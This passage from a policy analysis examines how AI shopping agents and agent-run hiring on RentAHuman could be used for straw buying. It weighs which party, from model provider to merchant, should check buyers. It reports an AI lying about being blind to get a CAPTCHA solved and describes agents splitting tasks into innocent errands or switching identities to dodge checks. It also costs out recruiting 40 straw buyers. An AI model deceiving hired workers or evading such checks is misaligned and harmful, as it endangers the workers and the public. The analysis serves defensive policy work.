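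Pooling also spreads mistakes, which is a serious disadvantage. A shop that wrongly flags a customer normally loses one sale. If eight shops share the flag, the customer may be unable to buy from any of them, and each refusal could look like further evidence against the customer. Shops should therefore share the facts of an order, such as the product, quantity and buyer, and not just a label marking someone as suspicious. Limiting the pool to listed goods would also keep out most people's shopping.

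### Keeping records and correcting mistakes

Keeping flags for a long time helps investigators, but most of the people flagged will be innocent. With the broadest screen in the table, a year's flags would include 99,999 harmless orders and 90 malicious ones. The stored data also needs protection, and even a specialist agency can fail to provide it. In 2026, the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had not met several requirements for protecting the data in its reports, according to FedScoop.

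A sensible rule would set different retention periods for sales records and suspicions. Sellers could keep the record of a restricted sale for the 18 months that EU law requires, and delete a flag on an order soon after a reviewer dismisses it. An authority could keep a report of a suspicious order for longer, but should have to review it after a fixed period and delete it if nothing came of it.

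People whom the system wrongly flags need a way to appeal. Review by trained staff should prevent some errors, but it doesn't help a customer whose order the reviewer also misjudges. Appeals are difficult to design because telling a customer about a report could warn a real attacker. US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

However, a customer always finds out when an order is refused or delayed, so the seller can offer a quick appeal against that decision without mentioning any report. The chemistry teacher could send a letter from the school and have a different member of staff review the order. An independent body could investigate complaints about reports and correct the file without confirming to the customer that a report existed. It should also be able to order companies to restore an account. Losing access to one shop is a nuisance,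 but someone who relies on an agent for most of their shopping could lose a great deal if the deployer closed their account over one mistaken flag.

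## Checks on agents that hire people

An AI agent that can't buy a product itself can pay a person to buy it. That person becomes a straw buyer, perhaps without realising it. The shop sees an ordinary customer with genuine documents, and rules written for agents' purchases don't apply because no agent takes part in the sale.

People recruited straw buyers long before AI agents existed, but the recruiter usually had to know or meet the buyer, so the buyer could later describe the recruiter. A worker who finds the job on a website may have seen only a display name and a paragraph of instructions. The worker may not know whether a person or an agent wrote the instructions, who will end up with the product, or what it is for.

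Asking the agent may not help, because it may lie. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) describes how an AI hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. The article also warns that an agent could hire a nominee to set up a company in person. An agent can therefore hire people to get past many checks that depend on a human turning up, not only those in shops.

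### RentAHuman and its checks on employers

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Almost 600,000 workers had registered by March. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. A profile costs nothing to create, so far fewer people must actually work through the site. The company has a team of three, according to *RentAHuman*, a page by its investor, Y Combinator.

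An agent can search the profiles by skill and price and contact someone directly, or it can post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. It can hire up to 500 people through one posting. The platform holds the hirer's money in escrow and releases it once the worker sends proof that the job is done, such as a photograph. The company says it has handled tasks such as taking photos in shops and picking up supplies.

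The checks on whoever posts a job are light. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's instructions for connecting an agent. The agent can register itself with a name and an email address, with "no Google OAuth or human operator" required, or a human operator can enter a pairing code that links the agent to their account. Each agent gets a cryptographic key, which prevents others from posting in its name. But an agent can create several identities and switch between them, and a key doesn't show who is behind an identity.

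Payment provides a better link to a person. Standard accounts put money into escrow through Stripe's checkout page, so Stripe and a bank will usually know whose card was used. Some business accounts pay only after the work is complete. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* adds that hirers can pay with a stablecoin, in which case there may be no verified name.

RentAHuman looks more closely at workers. It encourages hirers to check whether a worker's profile is verified, and in March it offered verified accounts for $9.99 a month. In JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer reports being told during registration that the site's tasks weren't available in Iran. The platform can evidently screen people, but it has mostly screened workers.

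### The February study

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed 303 postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. Together they offered 12,049 places for workers. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke postings that offered about a million dollars each.

The site's servers gave each posting an identifier that depended on how it arrived. According to these identifiers, 99 postings (32.7%) came from software that connected directly to the platform instead of using the website. The share posted by agents could be higher, because an agent can also operate a web browser, or lower, because a person can write a task and have a simple script submit it.

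The timing suggests that a lot of the posting was automatic. The median gap between programmatic postings was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for postings made through the website. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some postings also included instructions for workers to send their results to an address where a program would collect them.

Workers could not tell any of this from the label describing the hirer, which was "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

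Mehta and Deshkumar each judged separately whether every posting was relevant to security, and agreed closely. They sorted the abuse into six classes:

| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else to use | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
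| Getting around login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The largest class may overstate the problem, because seven of its 12 postings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar included them because someone could use the same method to gather information for an attack, but the calls look harmless. None of the six classes consists of buying restricted goods, so straw buying through the site is a plausible risk that the study did not observe.

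People also hire freelancers for this kind of abuse. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring freelancers, involved similar work.

Mehta and Deshkumar then tried seven simple screening rules. Most flagged postings with telltale content, such as requests to create accounts, share passwords or move the conversation to another app. One flagged postings that offered many places at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 of those flags as correct and one as a false positive.

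That result is weak evidence that the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the 303 postings and then tested them on the same postings. Anyone who already knows which postings are bad can keep adjusting the rules until they catch every one. Mehta and Deshkumar also did not count obvious test and spam postings as false positives. A fair test would apply the unchanged rules to postings that nobody had seen when writing the rules.

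The study's counts are also inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 cases, and two postings appear in more than one class, so at least 16 of the 51 correct flags belong to no class. The rule on low pay and many places alone produced 34 correct flags, which may explain some of the difference. The study is decent evidence that crude abuse was easy to find and still online, but a platform can't use it to estimate how often the rules would fail.

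### Who posts jobs, and how many get done

A later count by YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found a similar pattern in the labels on 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The label was "human" on 676 (87%), an agent or bot on 72, and "other" on 31. These labels cannot be confirmed from the public data.

In October, Liteplo similarly told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Liteplo said the company can tell these people from agents because users identify themselves. But in February every programmatic posting was labelled as something other than "agent", so self-identification is poor evidence, and the 9% labelled as agents or bots in May may well be too low.

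Workers have to reveal much more than employers do. YeckehZaare found that employers asked for proof of the worker's identity in 31% of the listings, and for financial proof, such as a receipt or an account balance, in 10%. Nearly half of the listings required the worker to do something in the physical world. This requirement was more common in listings labelled as coming from agents or bots (75%) than in those labelled human (45%), but the agent and bot listings came from only 20 display names, so a few employers could account for the difference.

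Some workers accept jobs without knowing their purpose. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no explanation, and somebody took the job. It was probably harmless, but the worker had no way to know.

Few postings seem to lead to completed work. In February, 37 of the 303 had the status "completed", but 35 of those recorded no hired worker. Hirers had filled only 0.8% of the places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 97.4% of postings were at least partly filled, which can't be right, since 168 were still open. By the May count, hirers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, but YeckehZaare didn't measure how many of the others led to finished jobs.

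Becher reports Tani's figure of about 5,500 completed jobs by March. Even if each went to a different person, fewer than 1% of registered workers had done one. The site is therefore a less reliable source of straw buyers than its size suggests, but that offers little protection. The median posting in February attracted 29 applications, so a hirer who was serious and willing to pay could probably have found people.

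### What 40 straw buyers would cost

Suppose a product is dangerous only in quantity, and each person may buy one unit. Someone who wants 40 units needs 40 buyers:

40 units ÷ 1 unit per person = 40 workers

40 workers × $25 = $1,000

The goods and the platform's fee cost extra. One posting is enough to recruit everybody, so splitting purchases this way takes the organiser far less work than it took the people who collected cold medicine for makers of illegal drugs.

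The $25 is the median for all the February postings, and workers might want more if they have to show a passport. If they asked for $75, the total would be $3,000. Identification therefore raises the price, which may put off a teenager or someone acting on impulse. But it doesn't block the purchase, even with a shared log such as NPLEx, because every worker is a real person buying a permitted amount.

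What identification adds is witnesses. The shops would have 40 names, and each worker would know where the product went. After an attack, the police could trace the job from any one of them. To prevent an attack, at least one worker has to become suspicious and tell someone in time. If each worker independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

This is probably optimistic, since all 40 workers would read the same instructions, and a cover story that fooled one might fool the rest. An agent could also give each worker a slightly different story.

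A licence requirement is a better barrier than a purchase limit. In an EU country that issues licences for restricted precursors, each of the 40 workers would need one, and hardly anyone has one. Where a limit is the only control, it should apply to the person who ends up with the goods. A shop could ask each customer whether they are buying for somebody else and record that person's name. Two workers answering honestly would then be enough to expose a purchase over the limit, but only if they knew whose name to give.

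### The employer, the tax and the blame

The JURIST commentary raises the question of whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Existing law probably provides more of an answer than the question implies, because a court could attribute an agent's job offer to whoever set the agent to work, much as it would with a purchase. The worker's practical difficulty is finding that person when the payment doesn't arrive.

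Platforms can settle part of this in their terms. The *Participation Agreement* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, binds anyone who uses the site, "including by automated means". Users must also confirm that they have authority to bind any company they represent. A company would then find it hard to argue that only its software had agreed to the terms, though workers might still not know which company had hired them.

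Whether the worker is an employee is harder to settle. According to a JURIST commentary, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that an agent's exact instructions strengthen the case for employment because they leave the worker no room for judgement. That argument seems right for someone who works for the same hirer every week, but weak for a single ten-minute errand. In YeckehZaare's count, 19% of listings asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions, and those jobs are more likely to count as employment.

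Tax depends partly on the same question. An employer normally deducts tax from an employee's wages, while a contractor declares the income. An agent backed only by an email address can't run a payroll. Existing procedures concentrate on the worker here too. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity*, each US worker completes a tax interview and supplies official forms. Such records would help investigators identify the worker who ran an errand, but not the person who requested it. Asking hirers for tax details as well would be a small burden on honest businesses, since they need a receipt in their own name to claim the expense.

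A worker who unknowingly helps with a crime will often have a defence, because criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who buys one packet of cold medicine for a stranger they believe is ill is unlikely to be guilty of helping a drug maker. A worker who ignores obvious warning signs, or who signs something, is in a worse position. For example, a worker hired for one errand who signed the EU's form for business customers would be vouching for a purpose they could not check.

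The principal may have a defence too. JURIST warns that the principal may never have written or seen the instruction that broke the law. An agent can divide one goal, such as learning someone's daily movements, into many errands that each look innocent, and give each one to a different person. Prosecutors would then need the original request to the agent, but the platform may have records of only the errands.

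A government could protect careful workers by creating a legal defence for anyone who accepted a job from a verified principal, was told its purpose and had no good reason to doubt what they were told. Workers would then have a reason to prefer postings that included this information. The defence wouldn't cover anyone who carried on after a clear warning.

### Which remedies would help

Verifying whoever posts a job is the most useful place to start, and it would be cheap. The 779 listings in May came from 469 display names, while the site had hundreds of thousands of workers. At $5 per check, verifying them all would cost about $2,300 if each name was a separate hirer. Some hirers may have used several names, and more will have joined since, but even ten times as many checks would cost less than $25,000. RentAHuman could make its optional pairing code compulsory and verify the person who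 enters it.

In ACAMS Today, Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network proposes a broader rule that would require any business or service, including trade through online platforms, to have a human who is liable for it. A licensed professional might confirm that the human exists. For a $25 errand, this confirmation would probably cost more than the errand, so the platform's own check seems sufficient.

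People can transfer verified accounts to others. Indicator reported in June 2025 on companies that pay people to rent out LinkedIn profiles with verified identities. A hirer could also recruit a straw employer, the way a buyer might recruit a straw buyer. Verification also wouldn't catch a hijacked agent, because the agent's principal is genuine. But it would let the platform add up everything that one principal's agents post, which the platform can't do reliably while an agent can create new identities at will.

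The platform could easily tell workers that an agent is hiring, because it can see which channel each posting came through. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend displaying this. It would correct a misleading label, but most workers on a site called RentAHuman presumably already expect to deal with agents. They would learn more from the name of the responsible person or company, the purpose of the task, and who will receive anything they buy. A signed mandate could support some of these details. For ordinary errands, the platform could keep the name private and show only that it had verified someone. A worker who has to buy or hand over regulated goods should see the name.

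Platforms can also bar some tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits fraud and phishing. It also forbids hirers from collecting workers' personal information, which a large share of RentAHuman's listings request. A rule against straw buying could bar any task that requires workers to use their own identity document or purchase allowance to obtain goods for an unnamed person. RentAHuman's instructions for agents include a sample posting for collecting a parcel from a post office, which says the worker "must have valid ID". Under this rule, the posting would have to name the recipient. Banning all collection on behalf of others would go too far, because people who can't leave home need others to collect their parcels and medicine.

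Bans work badly when someone splits a task into innocent pieces or describes it in innocent words. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a human should approve postings above a set risk level, based on the number of openings, the pay and the type of task. That would probably catch a single request for 40 buyers, but to catch 40 separate requests, the platform would have to apply the threshold to each principal's combined postings. Deployers can also add their own checks. For example, Sazabi, which connects its agent to RentAHuman, lets customers switch off the tools that post jobs and make payments.

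Escrow mainly protects workers from hirers who don't pay. One of the two researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot. The hirer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect hirers often do this, since so many "completed" postings recorded no worker. But hirers may also have closed postings after finding nobody suitable. The researchers want platforms to make hirers either pay or formally reject the work before closing a job that people have applied for.

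RentAHuman's current system deals with some of this. In one example in its instructions, the money goes to the worker automatically two days after the deadline if the agent does nothing. However, an agent can set up a posting so that people upload photos or videos without applying first. The hirer then has the work before choosing whom to pay, so the platform should lock the money in escrow before anyone can upload.

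Escrow does little for the victims of a harmful task. It may make such tasks easier to arrange, because strangers will work for an anonymous hirer if they trust the platform to pay. Escrow could discourage harm if it also paid workers who stopped for a good reason. Currently, a worker who has spent an hour travelling and then finds the job suspicious has a financial incentive to finish it. The platform could freeze the payment, review the task and pay for the time already spent.

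Workers could contribute most by reporting concerns, since they may be the only humans who see both the instructions and the place where the goods go. If better warnings and a simple way to report doubled each worker's chance of reporting from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one report from 40 workers would rise from 55% to 80%. The legal duty to report should fall on the platform. A duty on workers would probably backfire, because someone who feared punishment for reporting late might say nothing. When a worker raises a concern, the platform should review the principal's other postings and send any reasonable suspicion to the authorities.

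A report can keep the goods from the buyer only if it comes before the handover. For any task involving regulated goods, the platform could therefore require the worker to confirm the recipient's name before handing anything over, and to keep the goods or return them to the shop if the name doesn't match.

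## Who should carry the duty: the model provider, the payment rail or the platform

For dangerous goods, the main duty should stay with the merchant, which knows what it is selling and can stop the order before it ships. The model provider, the payment rail and the platform each hold information that the merchant lacks, but a buyer can avoid any of them. Hiring is different because the platform is usually the only company that sees the task.

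### Six tests

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. A gatekeeper prevents misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, as a shop does when it refuses to sell acid. If the shop reports the attempted purchase to the authorities, it is acting as a whistleblower.

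Kraakman argues that a gatekeeper duty makes sense if penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and companies have too little reason of their own to step in. The companies must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to stop it even if the wrongdoer tries another supplier. Attackers who expect to die don't fear prosecution, and a shop earns the same profit whatever the customer does with the acid, so there is a good case for some gatekeeper. Finding a company that can detect and stop the misconduct reliably and cheaply is harder.

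The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made cost central in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call that party the least-cost avoider. Together, these ideas suggest six questions to ask about each company:

1. Does it know who the principal is?
2. Does it see the goods or the task?
3. Can it find out the purpose?
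4. Can it refuse before the harm is done?
5. Can a refused buyer easily go round it?
6. What would the check cost, and who would end up paying?

For goods that could kill many people, it matters most that the company carrying the duty can refuse a sale in time and that buyers can't easily avoid it. A company that learns everything about a buyer a week too late can help investigators but can't stop the sale.

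### The model provider

The model has to process the principal's instructions to the agent, so a provider that runs the model on its own servers could learn things that no shop can. If someone asks how to injure a neighbour and then tells the agent to buy acid, the shop gets an ordinary order, but the provider could connect the two requests and stop the agent before it contacts anyone.

Model providers already verify some customers. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models in their own products. Someone must show a government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI added a check for people who want to use its models for sensitive cybersecurity work. Both checks depend on what a customer could do with the product, as do the rules on chemical precursors.

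A model provider's identity checks cover the account holder. If that is a company with a shopping app, a provider such as OpenAI doesn't learn who uses the app. Chan and colleagues point out that some digital services can trace an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous user, not to a legal person.

A provider can do nothing about an open-weight model on somebody's own computer, because it receives no message when the agent places an order. Criminals already use agents that they control themselves, not just consumer apps. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, describes a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Open-source agents can still call a model on a company's servers, so a provider might have noticed part of this campaign.

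One argument for giving the duty to model providers is that many harmful buyers don't plan carefully. Someone who wants acid after an argument probably won't set up a private model first. The duty would stop some impulsive buyers but miss the most determined ones, who are also the most likely to plan a large attack.

It would also be intrusive, because to discover an intention, a provider would have to monitor conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and jobs. A narrower version would check only the basket. Just before checkout, the agent's software would compare the products with a list of restricted goods, and ask for verification and a purpose if it found a match. This check could run inside the encrypted computer that Meta is planning for Muse, without Meta learning what else the customer buys. But it wouldn't detect the question about the neighbour, and detecting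 such questions was the main reason to give the duty to the provider.

Many agents also combine models from several companies. In Arbel and colleagues' hypothetical about the homeowner's internet connection, one company's agents consult a second company's model and an outside mapping service. Afterwards, the companies insist that their software stayed within the homeowner's instructions. If each provider sees only part of the task, they can all carry out their duties properly and still miss the danger.

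### What happened to the cloud proposal

The closest precedent is the US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to require bank-style customer checks by cloud computing companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the proposal covered American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would have had to report dealings with foreign customers that they knew could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A company that deliberately ignored signs of this risk would have been treated as knowing about it.

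The identification duty was aimed at foreign customers, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them.

The Commerce Department's proposed KYC rule for AI cloud services rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, still described the rule as a proposal, and the department doesn't appear to have made it final since.

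In May 2025, the department announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of controls on advanced chips and AI. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, no American export control would then restrict the supply of cloud computing itself. But Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that a company may still need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if it has "knowledge" that the chips will be used to train AI models for a Chinese company.

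A duty that depends on what a company knows costs much less than collecting every customer's passport, but it gives companies a reason not to ask questions. The department's guidance partly corrects this by treating a customer's Chinese headquarters as a warning sign that the company must look into. A rule for agents could similarly require companies to ask questions when an agent puts a restricted product in its basket.

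Even supporters of the cloud proposal didn't expect it to work for long. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Nover that China would eventually find a way round it, but that it "buys us a few years". The delay could still be worthwhile if a government uses it to build something better.

American rules check chip manufacturing more strictly. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule for chip factories and the firms that package and test chips, with a "Know Your Customer" vetting form and lists of approved designers. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so a customer they refuse has almost no other supplier. Leading model providers are also few, but anyone can copy a model once its provider releases it for download.

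### The deployer as an alternative

When the deployer and the model provider are different companies, the deployer is usually the better candidate because it has the customer's account and can follow one instruction across several sellers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent in a single message to book a trip to Miami and order a carry-on bag. The airline, hotel and shop each handle their own part, while the deployer can see the whole request. It would also see the whole order if a customer bought eight ordinary products, dangerous only in combination, from different sellers. The deployer can question the customer in the same conversation, before paying for anything.

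There may be thousands of deployers, many of them small, and a regulator can't inspect them all, but it could make the large model providers do some of the inspecting. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators already make big firms write inspection rights into their contracts with other companies, and pressure or punish those companies if they break the rules. A model provider could require every shopping app that uses its model to verify customers who order listed goods, and cut off apps that don't.

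Giving this duty to the model provider would save public money, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If the provider cut off a small app by mistake, the app could go bankrupt within weeks. The provider might also run a competing app. The duty should therefore require the provider to give reasons for cutting off an app and allow a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

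The deployer has a conflict of interest too, since a company that takes a fee on each sale loses money when it refuses one. A person who runs their own agent is also its deployer, so a would-be attacker could be responsible for checking themselves. Sellers can deal with this without banning self-run agents by doing the whole check themselves when an order for a listed product arrives without a deployer's confirmation.

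### The payment rail

A bank usually has better evidence of its customer's identity than any other company involved in the purchase, and it can decline a payment in about a second. Card networks can also set rules for other companies. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register with the network and to verify and authenticate each user's instruction. A government could build on this by requiring networks to admit only deployers that know who their users are.

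An ordinary card payment shows the seller and the amount, but not what was bought. A $30 payment to a hardware shop could be for paint or strong acid. Some banks let customers block whole categories of seller, such as gambling sites, but few would want to block all hardware shops.

Sellers could use a payment code to flag a restricted product, and the bank could then require the cardholder's fingerprint. This would provide good evidence that the cardholder personally approved the purchase, while keeping the rest of the basket private. But it works only if the seller recognises the product, in which case the seller could also ask for a licence.

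Payment systems are also poorly suited to making judgements. They rely on "predictable rules" and must return the same answer every time, according to an April note from the International Monetary Fund that Gordon quotes. That works for checking whether the cardholder has approved an order, but not for assessing why a hairdresser wants industrial acid.

The rail may also become easier to replace. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster suggested in June that the choice of rail may hardly matter once two agents have settled identity and authorisation. An agent whose card payment fails could then offer the seller a stablecoin instead. A duty on card companies alone would push dangerous purchases towards the rails whose operators know least about their users.

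Large US banks have recently used their power to refuse agents. In October, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Chief executive Jamie Dimon cited "rogue agents" as the reason, Hong reports. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi also bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

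Banks have a financial reason to block agents, as well as a real security one. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average in the United States, to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who calculated that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold in deposits that earn no interest would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. If a law gave banks a broad duty to keep out dangerous agents, they could use it to keep out competition. A power to refuse only payments for listed goods would be much harder to misuse.

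Blocking agents doesn't fully work. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have found agents in customers' accounts in breach of bank policies. A bank can instead let agents in and limit what they do. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers had to approve each trade and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

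### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Banks, merchants and agent companies are already arguing over who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan's merchant services, told Payments Dive that it isn't clear who must correct the mistake if an agent buys something nobody asked for. The problem was also a major topic at the March meeting in Houston of the U.S. Payments Forum, which brings together banks, card networks and merchants, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

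Without a settled rule, some large banks are passing losses from AI agents on to their customers. Wells Fargo told customers that from 24 November it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if the customer had made them (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). California is examining whether large banks are shifting these losses to customers unfairly (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

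Merchants fear that they will pay for disputed agent purchases. When a customer disputes a card purchase, the bank can take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Merchant Risk Council's *2026: The Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree* predicts many more chargebacks, mostly from honest causes such as an agent ordering the wrong size or a customer regretting the purchase. Neither is the fault of a shop that filled the order correctly.

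At the November banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026) announces that Meta joined a financial industry coalition in June to present a white paper on liability and authority. American Express has gone further than most by offering its own protection for agent purchases, in the hope that others will adopt a shared standard, Payments Dive reports.

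The New York attorney is mostly right by Calabresi's test. Customers can choose a reputable agent and set a low budget, but they can't inspect the model or notice malicious text on a page that only the agent reads. The deployer can test the software, fix it and add an approval step. If customers bear the whole loss, the company best able to prevent it has less reason to try. Customers should still pay when the agent did exactly what they asked. Courts may decide some of these cases. Financial services lawyers say that growing use of agents in transactions could test consumer protection laws and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

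But a fair answer would not uncover people who buy dangerous goods, because they have nothing to dispute. Lawmakers can learn from the banks how easily a company moves a burden by rewriting its terms. A law on customer checks should say that no contract can transfer the duty to the customer.

### The platform

A marketplace sees the product, the seller and everything else the buyer's account has ordered there. It can hold an order or remove a listing within minutes. Large marketplaces already verify sellers, so checking some buyers as well would cost them little per order.

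Buyers can avoid a marketplace by going directly to a seller's website. An agent makes this easier because it can search hundreds of small sites that a person would never find. Marketplaces also have a stake in which agents buyers use. Amazon blocks Muse from its retail site, and a general duty to keep dangerous agents out would give any marketplace an excuse to favour its own agents.

The EU's division of labour seems right for goods. The seller verifies the buyer, while the marketplace provides the tools and looks for suspicious patterns. This puts the identity check on the seller, which is involved even when there is no marketplace. When a marketplace sells its own stock, it is also the seller and should do both jobs.

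The case for putting the duty on the platform is strongest in hiring. Unlike the worker or the shop, the platform can see all the errands that one principal posts, what each pays and who receives the goods, and it can freeze the money. A hirer could recruit on social media instead, but would lose the escrow that reassures workers.

If the check deters honest hirers, the platform loses fees, so no platform will want to be the first to introduce it. A legal duty on all platforms would remove that problem.

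### The merchant

Merchants do well on several of the tests. They know what they sell, they can refuse an order before dispatch, and every lawful purchase goes through them. They also have a delivery address, even when the buyer pays from an anonymous wallet.

The main weakness of relying on shops is that there are so many of them. Even if only 5% sell without checking the buyer, an agent can probably find one within about fourteen attempts. A deployer can stop its agent if it notices the agent trying one chemical supplier after another, and so can a contact point that quickly receives reports of refused orders. A self-run agent has no outside deployer watching it, so those reports are the main protection.

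Merchants also know little about the purpose of a purchase, and a small shop can check an agent's explanation only by contacting the employer or school it names. A licence solves most of this problem for private buyers, but it will remain harder to solve for business buyers.

A seller in another country may ignore the rule, and EU law is hard to enforce against a small website abroad. Shared standards might help, but several participants in an August discussion doubted that payment firms would agree on any across borders, and expected "walled gardens" along national lines (Clifford Chance, *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape*, 2026). Customs officers and parcel companies would then have to find the goods without the seller's help.

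### Three orders for the same bottle

Suppose three people each want a bottle of restricted acid. The first asks a hosted agent such as Muse, which pays by card on a marketplace. The second runs an agent at home on an open-weight model, and it pays a supplier directly in stablecoin. The third uses a company's agent in their browser, where they are already logged in to a shop that has their card on file.

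| Company | Hosted agent, card, marketplace | Self-run agent, stablecoin, direct seller | Agent in the principal's browser, saved card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Could see the instruction, unless encryption prevents it; can stop the agent | Sees nothing | Could see the instruction, if the model runs on its servers |
| Deployer | Knows the account and the whole task; can stop the agent | Is the principal | Knows the account and the whole task; can stop the agent |
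| Payment rail | Knows the cardholder, the seller and the amount; can decline | Sees two wallet addresses and the amount; may not know either owner | Knows the cardholder, but the payment looks like any other |
| Platform | Sees the acid and the buyer's other orders; can hold the order | Takes no part | Takes no part, if the shop has its own site |
| Merchant | Sees the acid and the address; can refuse | Sees the acid and the address; can refuse | Sees the acid and the address; can refuse, but may not know an agent is ordering |

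If the agent is hosted, almost any of the parties could carry the duty, and a government that tested its rule only on orders like this would think the problem easy. If the agent is self-run, only the merchant and perhaps a stablecoin company are left to carry it. The stablecoin company can freeze tokens at a particular address, but it would need a reason, and it couldn't tell from the payment that anyone had bought acid.

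An order that an agent places through a browser is probably the hardest case, because it looks normal. The shop has an account in the customer's name, and the bank has a record of the card being used there. A rule that applied only to declared agents would not cover such an order. Meta is developing a standard with the customer-service company Sierra through which a personal agent would identify itself, but a dishonest principal could turn off the identification. The merchant should therefore treat every remote buyer of restricted acid the same way, whether or not it suspects an agent.

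If any of the three agents hired a person to collect the acid from a shop, the merchant would see only a human customer, so the hiring platform would be the most useful addition to the table.

### One duty-holder or several

A single duty-holder has the advantage that everyone knows whom to blame. How much it can achieve depends on three things:

share of dangerous orders stopped = share that reach the company × share it recognises in time × share of refused buyers who don't succeed elsewhere

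Take a duty on deployers, with made-up figures. If 60% of dangerous orders go through a hosted agent, deployers recognise half of them, and a third of the refused buyers then succeed by another route, the duty stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 20% of dangerous orders. Suppose a duty on merchants would stop 40%. If the two checks worked independently, together they would stop:

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) = 52%

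That is a clear improvement if merchants stay as careful as before, but a shop that receives an order marked as checked by Meta may treat its own check as a formality. If that halved what merchants catch, from 40% to 20%, the combined figure would be 36%, which is worse than merchants alone.

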